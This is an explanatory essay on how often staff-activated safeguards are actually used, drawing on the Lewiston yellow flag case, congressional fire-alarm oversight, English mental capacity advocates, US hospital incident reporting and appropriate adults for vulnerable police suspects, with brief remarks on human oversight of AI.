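# Whether safeguards that depend on staff to activate them are used in practice

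## What these safeguards are and how they are meant to work

A staff-activated safeguard is a protective procedure that starts only when a staff member refers a case, calls for help, reports a concern, overrides a system or stops work. One example is Maine's "yellow flag" process for taking guns from a dangerous person. In September 2023 the Sagadahoc County sheriff's office had grounds to start this process against Robert Card, an Army reservist. Nobody in the office started it, and on 25 October Card shot and killed 18 people in Lewiston.

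Maine's 2019 yellow flag law lets police ask a court for an order to temporarily seize the weapons of someone they consider a threat, according to Ocean State Media's *Lewiston Commission*. After the shootings, Maine's governor appointed the Independent Commission to Investigate the Facts of the Tragedy in Lewiston (2024), whose members agreed unanimously that the sheriff's office had enough evidence to act. They also cautioned that Card might have carried out a mass shooting even without the guns he owned in September. Nobody used New York's similar "red flag" law either, although Card had spent part of that summer in a psychiatric hospital there, according to ABC News' *Final report outlines missed opportunities to stop Maine's deadliest shooting*.

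Hospitals, care services, prisons, detention centres and airlines have procedures that depend on staff to activate them, and so do organisations that put a person in charge of an AI system. Each has criteria, the written conditions under which staff should activate it. A case that meets the criteria is an eligible case, whether or not anyone notices it.

### Four ways to start a safeguard

Safeguards differ in how much they leave to the person on duty. Some work only if staff activate them. Others have an automatic trigger that acts when a measurement crosses a set limit. Universal screening checks everyone who enters a process, so nobody has to decide whom to check. A default safeguard applies to every eligible case unless someone opts out.

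| Design | What starts it | What still depends on staff | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-activated safeguard | A member of staff acts | Noticing the case, deciding, carrying out the procedure | A nurse calls an emergency team |
| Automatic trigger | A measurement crosses a limit | Maintaining the device and answering it | Heat opens a sprinkler |
| Universal screening | A person enters the process | Following up a positive result | Scanners check every passenger's bag |
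| Default safeguard | A case meets the criteria | Opting cases out, rightly or wrongly | A clinic books a follow-up visit for every discharged patient |

Procedures often combine safeguards that apply to every case with ones that staff must activate. An airport scanner examines every bag, but an officer decides which ones to open.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements for human oversight of AI: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The on-the-loop arrangement is the clearest example of a staff-activated safeguard, because the system continues unless someone intervenes. With a person in the loop, the system automatically pauses for every decision, and only the refusal depends on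 the person.

### Why institutions rely on staff

The obvious reason to rely on staff to activate these safeguards is cost. A specialist team that answers calls can cover a far larger hospital than one that must examine every patient, and a court that hears only the petitions police bring need not involve anyone else. Institutions with few specialists therefore tend to keep them in reserve and ask front-line staff to decide when to call them.

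Staff can also weigh things that a fixed rule cannot. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the people who oversee AI systems are typically experts in the subject at hand or specialists trained to detect AI failures, because monitoring and intervening require expert judgement. A police officer needs the same kind of judgement to decide whether a frightened relative's account shows a likelihood of serious harm, which no sensor can measure.

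A safeguard can also harm people who did not need it. The yellow flag process involves taking people into protective custody and removing their property. Few people would want police to do that to every gun owner as a precaution, so the law requires an officer to have probable cause, a reasonable basis in evidence, before beginning.

*Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026) gives some support to this last reason. It simulated drones that look for wildfires and compared fully autonomous versions with one that issued public alerts only after a human approved them. Human approval greatly reduced false public alerts and added little overhead. The result depends on assumptions, including a limit on communication delays, and the system has not yet been validated at field scale. The result also covers only false alerts, although a person who can block a false alert could also block a true one.

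Staff activation also appeals to institutions because they can easily write a duty to intervene into a policy without giving anyone the time or authority to carry it out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight of AI can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

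Political scientists have argued about a version of this design choice for four decades, starting with the question of how the US Congress controls agencies it seldom appears to watch. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of what agencies do to find violations, correct them and discourage others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of straying from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy.

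The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, gives the annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when journalists and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

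McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are an efficient form of oversight. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) recounts their reasoning that outsiders do the work of watching, and Congress spends effort only where somebody has found a problem. Agencies that expect complaints may also behave better in advance, so a Congress that looks idle may be in control. The Congressional Research Service notes that outside experts and affected groups can monitor more activities, and in more depth, than Congress could by itself.

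All of this requires somebody to raise the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) attribute to McCubbins and Schwartz the view that interests with a grievance will "invariably" do so. The thought is natural enough, since people whom a decision has hurt have a motive to complain about it. Later writers have found several places where it fails:

- Some errors hurt nobody who is in a position to complain. Cameron and Gordon cite work by Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits: a client protests when an official wrongly refuses a claim, and keeps quiet when an official wrongly grants one.
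- Some people complain too much. In a model of appeal courts that Cameron and Gordon also discuss, a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops paying attention.
- Complaints may lack credibility. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that the people who raise alarms are by definition parties with a stake in the outcome. She adds that Congress itself determines how hard it is to raise one when it designs an agency's procedures.
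- There may be nobody watching. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies often lack the watchdog groups and press coverage that scholars take for granted at the federal level.

The efficiency argument also applies to staff-activated safeguards, but the assumption behind it is weaker, because the member of staff who must act is usually not the person who will suffer if nobody does. A nurse or a custody officer has a professional duty to call, but calling takes time and paperwork, and may mean an argument with a senior colleague.

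Events in Maine fit this pattern closely. As McCubbins and Schwartz assumed, the people with most at stake raised the alarm, but the safeguard failed when officials had to respond. Card's teenage son and the boy's mother went to the police in May 2023. In September a close friend texted two members of Card's Army unit that he feared a mass shooting, and one of them, a police officer in civilian life, wrote a statement intended as the evidence for a yellow flag order. The sheriff's office received both the text and the statement. Card's family had no legal power to start the process themselves, yet the sergeant handling the case left it to Card's brother to secure the guns. The Lewiston Commission called this an abdication of law enforcement's responsibility.

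### From eligible case to useful help

A staff-activated safeguard works only if a case meets the criteria, someone recognises that it does, decides to act and completes the procedure, and the response then helps. Each step can fail separately, and the Lewiston Commission found problems at almost all of them.

The sergeant said he could not establish probable cause because he had "not laid eyes" on Card. He misread the criteria and so failed to recognize that the case could meet them. Maine courts have long allowed an officer to rely on what other officers and witnesses know. He also did not search his own office's records, where a colleague's report from May described Card's paranoia and his 10 to 15 firearms. He considered the matter resolved, partly because nobody had asked to press charges.

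Completing the process would also have been awkward, because protective custody required a face-to-face meeting with Card. When the sergeant and a second deputy knocked on 16 September, they heard someone moving inside, got no answer and left after about 16 minutes. The sergeant then went on leave, and his supervisors assigned nobody else. The commissioners left open whether the last step would have gone well, saying that Card might have attacked anyway.

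Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence for people who supervise AI systems: they monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They also set out what these steps require. To recognize a risk, a supervisor must have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act, she needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. If she cannot deal with a risk herself, she can escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise, who must then recognize the risk and decide how to respond.

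The first three steps after eligibility give the use rate, the share of eligible cases in which staff activate the safeguard:

**use rate = recognition rate × decision rate × completion rate**

Each rate is conditional on the step before. The decision rate is the share of *recognised* cases in which someone decides to act, and the completion rate is the share of those decisions that end in a completed procedure. Multiplying the rates therefore gives the exact overall rate, even if the steps are not independent.

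Suppose that staff recognise 70 per cent of eligible cases, decide to act in 60 per cent of those, and complete the procedure in 90 per cent of the cases where they decide to act. The use rate is then 38 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). If the response helps half the time, the safeguard helps in only 19 per cent of eligible cases, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. If all four steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the safeguard would still help in only 66 per cent of eligible cases.

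With 1,000 eligible cases, the example runs as follows.

| Step | Rate | Cases remaining after this step | Cases helped if this step alone became perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.7 | 700 | 270 |
| Decision | 0.6 | 420 | 315 |
| Completion | 0.9 | 378 | 210 |
| Helpful response | 0.5 | 189 | 378 |

Of the three steps that make up the use rate, the decision has the lowest rate, so each point of improvement there helps the most people. Raising the decision rate by ten points, from 0.6 to 0.7, helps about 32 more people, while raising the completion rate by ten points, from 0.9 to 1.0, helps 21. An institution that responded to these figures by simplifying its forms would be working on the step where improvement helps the fewest people, unless the simpler forms also made staff more willing to decide.

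In this example, even a flawless response team would help only 378 people, because it never hears about the other 622. Improving the response looks even more promising because it currently works only half the time. The people who run the team may easily miss the limit, since they see only the cases in which somebody called.

The arithmetic leaves out the resources each improvement requires, and a ten-point gain in recognition may take far more than a ten-point gain elsewhere. It also assumes that the other rates stay the same when one improves, but in practice they change. Training staff to recognise borderline cases may lower the share of recognised cases in which they decide to act, and a large rise in calls may leave the response team too busy to help as often as before.

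### Misses, false alarms and low counts

A miss is an eligible case in which nobody activated the safeguard. The example has 622 misses. A false alarm is an activation in a case that turns out not to need it. Eligibility depends on the criteria as they applied at the time, but a false alarm can be identified only afterwards. A nurse's call to an emergency team can therefore meet the criteria exactly and still be a false alarm, if the patient recovers without treatment.

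Both terms come from the study of signal detection, which Gaube and colleagues apply to AI oversight. An overseer collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to step in. If she demands less evidence, she will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. Better information can reduce both errors, but changing the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. Where the threshold should sit depends on how much harm each error does. The person on duty may see those harms quite differently from the public, since a false alarm can embarrass her the same day, while a miss may never be noticed.

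A low count of activations does not by itself show whether staff are underusing a safeguard, because it leaves out how many cases qualified. Before 25 October 2023, the Sagadahoc sheriff's office had never sought a yellow flag order, while 10 of Maine's 16 county sheriff's offices had begun at least one petition. Someone who saw only that record could have concluded that the county was peaceful. Similarly, if two hospitals each make four justified calls in a month, but the first has five eligible patients and the second has forty, their use rates are 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

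McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress might be quiet because its fire alarms were keeping the agencies in line. But Congress could also be quiet because the alarms were too hard to reach. To tell the two apart, someone has to examine a sample of cases in which nobody raised an alarm, which is what McCubbins and Schwartz call a police patrol.

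## Measuring how often they are used when they should be

Activations are usually easy to count because each one produces a referral form, a call log or a court petition. Missed cases often leave no record, so the total number of eligible cases is much harder to count. A nurse who decides not to call the emergency team may have no form to fill in, and a nurse who does not realise that her patient qualifies will not know there is anything to record.

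A rise in activations can be as hard to interpret as a low count. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), and ten of them said their own incident data were sometimes difficult to interpret. If reports of one kind of event went up, staff might have become better at reporting it, or more patients might have been harmed.

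### Ways to estimate the eligible cases

The most direct method is a record review. Reviewers who had no part in the cases draw a random sample of files, identify the cases that met the criteria for the safeguard, and check whether staff activated it. They can do this months later, and because they look at every file in the sample, they find misses as readily as activations. But they can see only what somebody wrote down. Staff who overlooked a warning sign may not have recorded it, in which case reviewers will undercount the eligible cases and overestimate the use rate. Hindsight can make the rate look too low, since a reviewer who knows that the patient died may find the early signs more obvious than they were.

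Clinical assessment of a sample depends less on the files. A doctor or psychologist examines a random sample of people while they are still in the hospital or care home, then compares those who qualify with those whom staff referred. This is expensive, so samples tend to be small. If a psychologist assesses 200 people and finds 30 who qualify, six of whom staff had referred, the estimated use rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 37 per cent. People who are too ill or distressed to take part may also be the most likely to qualify. Under English law, mental capacity is specific to a time and a decision, so an assessment in March does not establish whether someone could have decided about an operation in January.

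Officials who have neither kind of study can compare areas. If two similar towns have very different referral rates, one is probably missing cases or referring too many. Inspectors can use this comparison to decide where to look first without examining individuals. But it doesn't show which town's rate is right, and the rates may differ because one town has an older or sicker population or keeps worse records. And if every area misses most of its eligible cases, their rates may be similar and nobody will notice the problem.

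The remaining option is to take a known prevalence from earlier research and apply it to the people who pass through the service:

**estimated use rate = activations in eligible cases ÷ (people seen × share expected to qualify)**

If staff activate a safeguard correctly 200 times among 10,000 people, the use rate is 40 per cent when 5 per cent of those people qualify, and 10 per cent when 20 per cent do. The use rate therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how many people qualify, which comes from earlier research. The earlier researchers may have studied a different population, or defined the condition more broadly than the safeguard's criteria do. Both problems can affect estimates of how many vulnerable suspects in police custody go without an "appropriate adult" to support them.

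### Mental capacity advocates in England

England's Independent Mental Capacity Advocates (IMCAs) show how much the measured rate of use can depend on the choice of denominator. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows other people to make certain decisions for someone who cannot make them because of an impairment of the mind or brain. An IMCA finds out what that person wants, represents those wishes, and can challenge the way the professionals reach their decision. Staff have to activate this safeguard, because an IMCA can act only after a council, an NHS body or a doctor makes a referral.

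*The Sixth Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA) Service* (Bonnerjea, 2014) describes a 35-year-old man whose social worker planned to move him into a small residential home after a stroke. The IMCA visited the home, found that he would spend most of the day in a wheelchair or a small bedroom, and pressed for alternatives. The man went to a specialist rehabilitation unit instead, and made enough progress to expect to live independently again. A published case study is likely to be one of the successes, but this one suggests what a person can lose when staff don't make a referral.

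*The Seventh Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA) Service* (Gordon, 2015) counted 1,730 IMCA referrals in 2013–14 in adult safeguarding cases, in which a council looks into suspected abuse or neglect. Councils concluded 88,280 such cases that year and recorded that the adult lacked capacity in 28 per cent of them, or about 24,000. IMCA referrals amounted to about 7 per cent of those 24,000 cases. The trade publication Community Care noted that the Department of Health had warned of low use in safeguarding for the third year running.

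The 7 per cent is not a compliance rate, because the law allowed councils and NHS bodies to appoint an IMCA in safeguarding cases but did not oblige them to. They could appoint one even for someone with a supportive family. Under the Act's code of practice, they were supposed to have a policy on when to do so. Strictly, only cases that met each body's own policy were eligible, and the national figures do not identify those cases.

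Councils' records of who had support are better evidence of unmet need. Where councils recorded this, only about half of the people who lacked capacity had support from an advocate, a relative or a friend. If that proportion held across all 24,000 cases, about 12,000 people would have gone through a safeguarding case without this support, roughly seven for every IMCA referral.

Other denominators give quite different percentages for the same 1,730 referrals.

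| Concluded safeguarding cases, 2013–14 | Number | IMCA referrals as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 88,280 | 2% |
| Adult recorded as lacking capacity | about 24,000 | 7% |
| The same, plus an estimate for cases with capacity unknown | about 35,000 | 5% |

In 29 per cent of cases, councils did not know whether the adult had capacity. The estimate in the last row assumes that people lacked capacity as often in those cases as in the others.

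A year earlier, Bonnerjea had compared 1,482 referrals with more than 173,000 safeguarding alerts, including those about people with full capacity, and found that fewer than 1 per cent of people had an IMCA's help. The number of referrals rose by about a fifth between the two years, but comparing the two annual percentages could make it look as if use had risen at least sevenfold. Even the count of referrals, supposedly the easy one, was unreliable. By the time Gordon wrote, the database showed 1,436 referrals for the earlier year, and she acknowledged concerns about whether its data were complete. The referrals and the cases also do not match exactly, because an IMCA can represent a person accused of abuse, while the 24,000 were alleged victims.

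For some other decisions, the law does require the responsible body to instruct an IMCA if a person who lacks capacity has no suitable relative or friend. These decisions are long-term moves, serious medical treatment, and applications to deprive the person of liberty in a hospital or care home. Gordon counted 5,392 referrals about moves and 2,132 about treatment. To calculate compliance rates, she would also have needed the number of people who faced each decision with nobody to represent them.

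Gordon looked instead for patterns that would be surprising if staff were referring everyone they should. Among referrals about serious treatment, 804 concerned people with a learning disability and 446 people with dementia, although dementia was about twice as common across all referrals. Treatment referrals from hospital doctors made up about 6 per cent of the total, and advocates told the department that clinicians often did not understand their role. Doctors may have been overlooking patients with dementia, but Gordon allowed that people with learning disabilities might face more of the treatments that the law counts as serious. Asian people made up 7.5 per cent of the population and 2.6 per cent of referrals. This gap may not reflect missed referrals either, because Asian people were younger on average and may have relied more on informal care.

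Deprivation-of-liberty referrals can be compared with a known total, the 13,038 applications made that year. IMCA referrals came to between 17 and 18 per cent of these, which Gordon thought made the 7 per cent in safeguarding even more concerning. The comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the people in those applications may have had a relative to speak for them, and more than half of the referrals were for IMCAs who support such a relative after the authorities have approved the arrangement. Only 880 referrals were for the role that the law requires when a person facing assessment has nobody appropriate to speak for them, which is about 7 per cent of applications, the same as in safeguarding.

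The applications were an incomplete count of the people who qualified, because a care home had to recognise that it needed to apply. According to Bonnerjea, Members of Parliament had found that care providers often did not know they needed to apply, and that the safeguards were used much less than predicted. In March 2014 the Supreme Court clarified the test so that it covered far more people, and applications rose tenfold. The earlier figures had therefore left out most of the people who qualified under the court's reading. The safeguarding percentage is also incomplete, because it omits abuse that nobody reported to a council.

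The number of referrals varied widely between areas. Durham and the London borough of Barking and Dagenham each recorded one IMCA referral of any kind in 2013–14, while Leeds recorded 425. Bonnerjea had already found wide disparities that population could not fully explain, and thought some areas had probably not yet absorbed their duties. But missing records probably explain part of the 2013–14 range, because Durham's neighbours Northumberland and Gateshead recorded 63 and 62.

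The department had also heard that some councils asked for an IMCA to support the relative in every deprivation-of-liberty case, while others never asked. Referring every case ensures that nobody who needs an IMCA is missed, which is also the aim of opt-out advocacy for mental health patients, but Gordon took it as a sign that councils were not considering who needed or wanted the help.

Since April 2015, new criteria in the Care Act 2014 have required councils to provide an independent advocate in safeguarding cases for anyone who would have substantial difficulty taking part in the process and has nobody appropriate to support them. According to Gordon, a person who lacks capacity always has substantial difficulty, so many of the 12,000 people without support in 2013–14 would have been entitled to an advocate under the new law. Eligible cases are now harder to count because people who have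 capacity can also qualify, so a council can no longer find them all by looking up who lacked capacity.

### Incident reports in US hospitals

Hospitals rely on incident reports that staff file to learn about harm to patients. HHS OIG could estimate how often staff failed to file one because it started from a sample of patients. Its 2012 study used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

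Reviewers screened the records for a diagnosis that was not present on admission, other evidence of possible harm, or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 cases that met at least one of these conditions and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Some caused temporary harm that needed treatment, and others led to a longer hospital stay, permanent disability or death. Hospitals supplied information on 293 of the events, of which their incident reporting systems had captured 40, or 14 per cent.

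Staff were no more likely to report an event when the harm was serious. They reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. They reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events linked to catheters. Hospitals had often made falls a focus of their safety work. A fall also happens at an obvious moment, whereas an infection develops over days.

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators to explain each unreported event, so the reasons are second-hand. The administrators thought staff had seen nothing they needed to report in 62 per cent of all events because, for example, no error was apparent, or the harm was a known side effect or had been slight. In another 25 per cent, staff commonly reported that type of event but had not this time. The administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

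If the administrators were right, staff recognised about 38 per cent of the events as reportable and reported about 36 per cent of those, or about 14 per cent of all the events. Better recognition alone would therefore have left many events unreported.

The use rate also depends on whose criteria determine which events should be reported. HHS OIG counted harm from medical care whether or not anyone had made a mistake, and the administrators it interviewed said they wanted staff to report all of it. But none of their hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report, and staff commonly thought incident reports were for errors. The use rate was 14 per cent for all the events administrators wanted reported, and about 36 per cent for those that staff seem to have regarded as reportable. Both figures may be somewhat low, because hospitals answered two years after the events, sometimes with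 poor records or worries about liability.

In July 2025 HHS OIG published a follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, based on 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had failed to capture 49 per cent of harm events, compared with 86 per cent in the first study. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Ann Maxwell (2025), a deputy inspector general, wrote that this suggested improvement and gave the underlying numbers. Physicians had found 299 events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them and confirmed that they had captured 94. That is 35 per cent of the 266, rather than the 51 per cent that the headline figure seems to imply, because HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16 per cent, as Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital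 surveillance systems* explains.

The follow-up counted "other surveillance systems" as well as incident reports. According to Fierce Healthcare, a review of medical records flagged 54 per cent of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 per cent. The first study also included some specialised systems, such as infection tracking, so the two measures overlap. Even so, hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming much more likely to report it.

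The explanations had changed little in the ten years between the two groups of patients. Staff did not consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, and about one in six were of a kind the hospital did not normally capture. HHS OIG recommended that the responsible federal agencies help to align the definitions of harm. The agencies agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events that had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

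Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and Maxwell found that they reported five. At one hospital, staff did not report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, and HHS OIG treated "don't know" as a failure to report. But counting any reportable events that the hospitals never captured would lower the rate further. In the earlier sample, which included events that hospitals had missed, state rules covered 35 of the 293 events and hospitals reported three.

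Cases where staff should have used a safeguard are easier to find when they are also recorded elsewhere. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the office's studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of the falls that caused major injury and put a Medicare-enrolled resident in hospital. Hospitals have records of these patients even when the nursing home reports nothing.

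### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | The share of documented eligible cases that staff missed, and which kinds they missed most | Cases whose signs nobody wrote down, or how clear the signs were at the time |
| Clinical assessment of a sample | Eligible people whom staff never noticed | A precise rate from a small sample, or a person's condition on an earlier date |
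| Comparison between areas | Places with unusually high or low use | Which area is right, or whether all of them miss most cases |
| Known prevalence | The rough size of a shortfall across a whole service | Which individuals staff missed, or a reliable rate where the population or definition differs |

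## Recognising that a case qualifies: vulnerable suspects in police custody

In England and Wales, the police must find an "appropriate adult" for every child they detain or interview as a suspect, and for every adult suspect who may be vulnerable. An appropriate adult is someone independent of the police, such as a relative, a social worker or a trained volunteer. They help the suspect communicate and understand their rights, and they check whether officers treat the suspect fairly. They cannot give legal advice, according to Sheffield City Council's *Acting as an Appropriate Adult*, but they can ask for a lawyer. Their conversations with the suspect are not legally privileged, so they may have to disclose them later.

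The appropriate adult's role grew out of a murder investigation. In 1972 police arrested two children and an 18-year-old man with a learning disability over the killing of Maxwell Confait, and they confessed after long interviews. The Court of Appeal later quashed their convictions because of scientific evidence, and a government inquiry found that officers had interviewed them without a parent or other responsible adult present. *There to help* (Bath, Bhardwa and colleagues, 2015) traces the role from that inquiry to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and its codes of practice.

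The custody officer, who is responsible for the people held at a police station, can tell from a date of birth that a child qualifies, but she has to notice signs that an adult does. Under the relevant rules, known as Code C, an adult qualifies if she has a reason to suspect that the person may struggle to understand or communicate, or may be prone to confusion or suggestion, and there is no clear evidence to the contrary. She does not have to diagnose a condition. Bath and colleagues stress that she then has no discretion and must call an appropriate adult even if the suspect does not want one. If officers followed Code C, nearly every failure to call an appropriate adult would happen because the officer had not recognised that the suspect qualified.

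### How often officers record a need

*There to Help 3* (Bath and Dehaghani, 2020) has the fullest national figures. Chris Bath runs the National Appropriate Adult Network, a charity that campaigns for better provision, and Roxanna Dehaghani is a legal scholar at Cardiff University. They sent freedom-of-information requests to all 43 territorial forces and the British Transport Police, asking how many adults each force had detained in the year to March 2019 and how often officers had recorded that an appropriate adult was needed. They asked the same about voluntary interviews, which suspects attend without being under arrest. Every force replied about custody, but only 36 of the 44 could say how often officers had recorded a need. For voluntary interviews, only 13 had usable figures.

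Officers recorded a need in 6.2 per cent of adult detentions and 3.5 per cent of voluntary interviews. The rate in custody ranged from 0.1 per cent in Warwickshire to 25.2 per cent in Sussex.

Some of that range comes from computer systems. Two forces told Bath and Dehaghani that staff had left the relevant optional field blank in about 95 per cent of cases. West Midlands Police recorded a need for an appropriate adult in 0.7 per cent of its 48,645 adult detentions, or about 350. NHS staff working with suspects in the two areas that cover most of the force saw only about a tenth of the people detained, yet they recorded 451 cases in which the person had an appropriate adult. Officers there must have called appropriate adults far more often than the force recorded a need for one. Similarly, the person who requested the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2022 and early 2023 told the force, after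 receiving them, that they probably understated its performance.

The recorded rate appears to have risen over time, although different bodies collected the figures in different ways. The BBC's *More appropriate adults needed to safeguard rights of detainees* gives the charity's figure for 2021. The Nuffield Foundation (2023) published an analysis of custody records from five forces, and the Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026) has the latest official statistics.

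| Year | Adult detentions with a recorded need or vulnerability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | 2.7% | Requests to forces |
| 2013/14 | 3.1% | 23 forces |
| 2017/18 | 5.9% | 31 forces |
| 2018/19 | 6.2% | 36 forces |
| 2021 | 7.3% | Requests to forces |
| 2022/23 | 6% | Custody records in five forces |
| 2024/25 | about 10% | Home Office, with a revised method |

The Home Office warns against comparing its figure with those for earlier years, because it has since worked with forces to make their reporting more consistent. The rise from 2.7 per cent probably includes some better recognition, but better record-keeping would also have raised the figure. *Voluntary Interviews* (Bath, 2023) put the recorded rate for adults interviewed voluntarily at 4.8 per cent in 2022/23, around half the rate in custody. No custody officer independent of the investigation oversees these interviews, and health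 staff are unlikely to have assessed the suspect beforehand.

### How many eligible suspects they miss

Bath and Dehaghani estimated the number of missed cases by applying prevalence figures to the year's roughly 985,000 detentions and voluntary interviews of adults. For the lower estimate, they assumed that 22 per cent qualified, as the charity's earlier reports had done. For the higher one, they used 39 per cent, the share of adults in custody whom McKinnon and Grubin had found, through clinical interviews, to have a mental disorder. The table also includes the 11 per cent figure that Bath and colleagues called a conservative estimate in 2015.

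| Assumed share who qualify | Eligible cases | Cases with no recorded need | Share that officers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 108,000 | 51,000 | 53% |
| 22% | 217,000 | 160,000 | 26% |
| 39% | 384,000 | 327,000 | 15% |

Bath and Dehaghani give 384,012 as the number of unrecorded cases at the 39 per cent rate. That figure is 39 per cent of all detentions and interviews, and Police Professional's *Vulnerable adults in police custody missing out on vital support, research shows* correctly reported it as the number of times an appropriate adult may have been required. Subtracting the 56,904 cases that officers recorded leaves about 327,000 unrecorded cases.

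None of these percentages measures how many people meet the legal test. McKinnon and Grubin were looking for mental disorder, and someone with a mild anxiety disorder may follow a police interview without difficulty. When they counted only psychosis, major depression, intellectual disability and incapacity to consent to their questionnaire, the share fell to about 26 per cent. Gudjonsson and colleagues came closer to measuring the legal test in 1993, when they judged that 35 per cent of adults interviewed as suspects had problems that might interfere with how they coped. Bath and Dehaghani acknowledge that no study has applied Code C's definition, and call for clinicians to conduct a study that does.

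The wording of Code C makes it hard to measure how often officers recognise that a case qualifies. An adult qualifies if an officer has *reason to suspect* vulnerability, so the number of eligible cases depends partly on what officers can see and what they ask. A man who hides his learning disability well may give no reason for suspicion, and on a strict reading the officer who misses it has complied, even though the safeguard exists to protect people like him. A clinician who assessed everyone in custody would count him but leave out people who had seemed confused and turned out not to be vulnerable, even though officers had reason to suspect vulnerability and therefore a duty to call an appropriate adult.

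Bath and Dehaghani also applied the custody percentages to voluntary interviews, where nobody knows what share of suspects are vulnerable. The share could be higher than in custody if police use these interviews to keep vulnerable people out of cells, or lower if police arrest vulnerable people more often.

The size of the shortfall is very uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. If officers had recorded every eligible case in 2018/19, only about 6 per cent of suspects would have qualified, roughly half the conservative estimate. The main reservation is that some suspects had an appropriate adult whom the force's figures left out, as in West Midlands.

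The latest Home Office figures help show where vulnerable suspects miss out on an appropriate adult. In 2024/25, police called an appropriate adult for 87 per cent of the adults counted as vulnerable, and one attended for 81 per cent, although the two figures come from different sets of forces. The 87 per cent is inflated because the Home Office counts a detainee as vulnerable whenever police called an appropriate adult, even if nobody had recorded a vulnerability. An earlier ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police Custody*, gave the share for whom one was called as 41 per cent, but some forces were then reporting something other than whether anyone had called.

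Suppose that 22 per cent of detained adults qualify for an appropriate adult, and that this group includes all of the 10 per cent whom police recorded as vulnerable. Police called an appropriate adult for 87 per cent of the people they recorded, so they would have called one for about 40 per cent of those who qualified (0.10 × 0.87 ÷ 0.22). Calling one for everyone they recorded would raise that share to only 45 per cent, while recording everyone who qualified would raise it to 87 per cent, even if the call rate for recorded people stayed the same.

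### Suspects whom health staff had assessed

NHS-funded liaison and diversion services place health staff in police stations and courts in England to find suspects with mental illness, learning disabilities and other needs. These staff screen and assess people themselves, so the services' records show what happened to suspects whose difficulties a professional had already found. In 2018/19 the services worked with adults in 68,581 cases. The suspect had an appropriate adult in 19 per cent of those cases, the same share as in 2016/17. The share ranged from zero to 55 per cent across areas.

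The services also help people whose only problem is drug use or poor physical health, so a low figure does not by itself prove that people who qualified were missed. But 68 per cent of clients without an appropriate adult (about 37,600) had at least one mental health issue. The published percentages imply that about three-quarters of all clients with a mental health issue had no appropriate adult. The share was roughly four in ten for clients with a learning disability, though rounding makes that figure imprecise. The learning disability figure is more telling, because a learning disability bears directly on whether someone can follow questions and understand a caution.

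Invisible symptoms do not easily explain these misses. Somebody in the building had recognised the person's difficulties, but the custody officer either did not learn of this in time or was not persuaded by it. Bath and Dehaghani found almost no correlation between the share of detainees who worked with a liaison and diversion service and the rate at which the local force recorded a need. In Kent, 35 per cent of adult detentions led to work with the service, and officers recorded a need in 9 per cent. In Sussex, the figures were 11 and 25 per cent. Bath and Dehaghani recommend that health staff assess people early enough to inform police decisions and tell officers about any reason to suspect vulnerability.

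They did find a higher average recorded rate in forces with a liaison and diversion service, 6.7 per cent against 2.7 per cent in six forces without one. The comparison is weak because they entered one of the six, Humberside, as zero although it had been unable to supply the figure. Without Humberside, the average for forces without a service is about 3.2 per cent, and West Mercia's rate of 0.4 per cent may also be partly due to poor records.

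### Why officers do not see it, or do not say so

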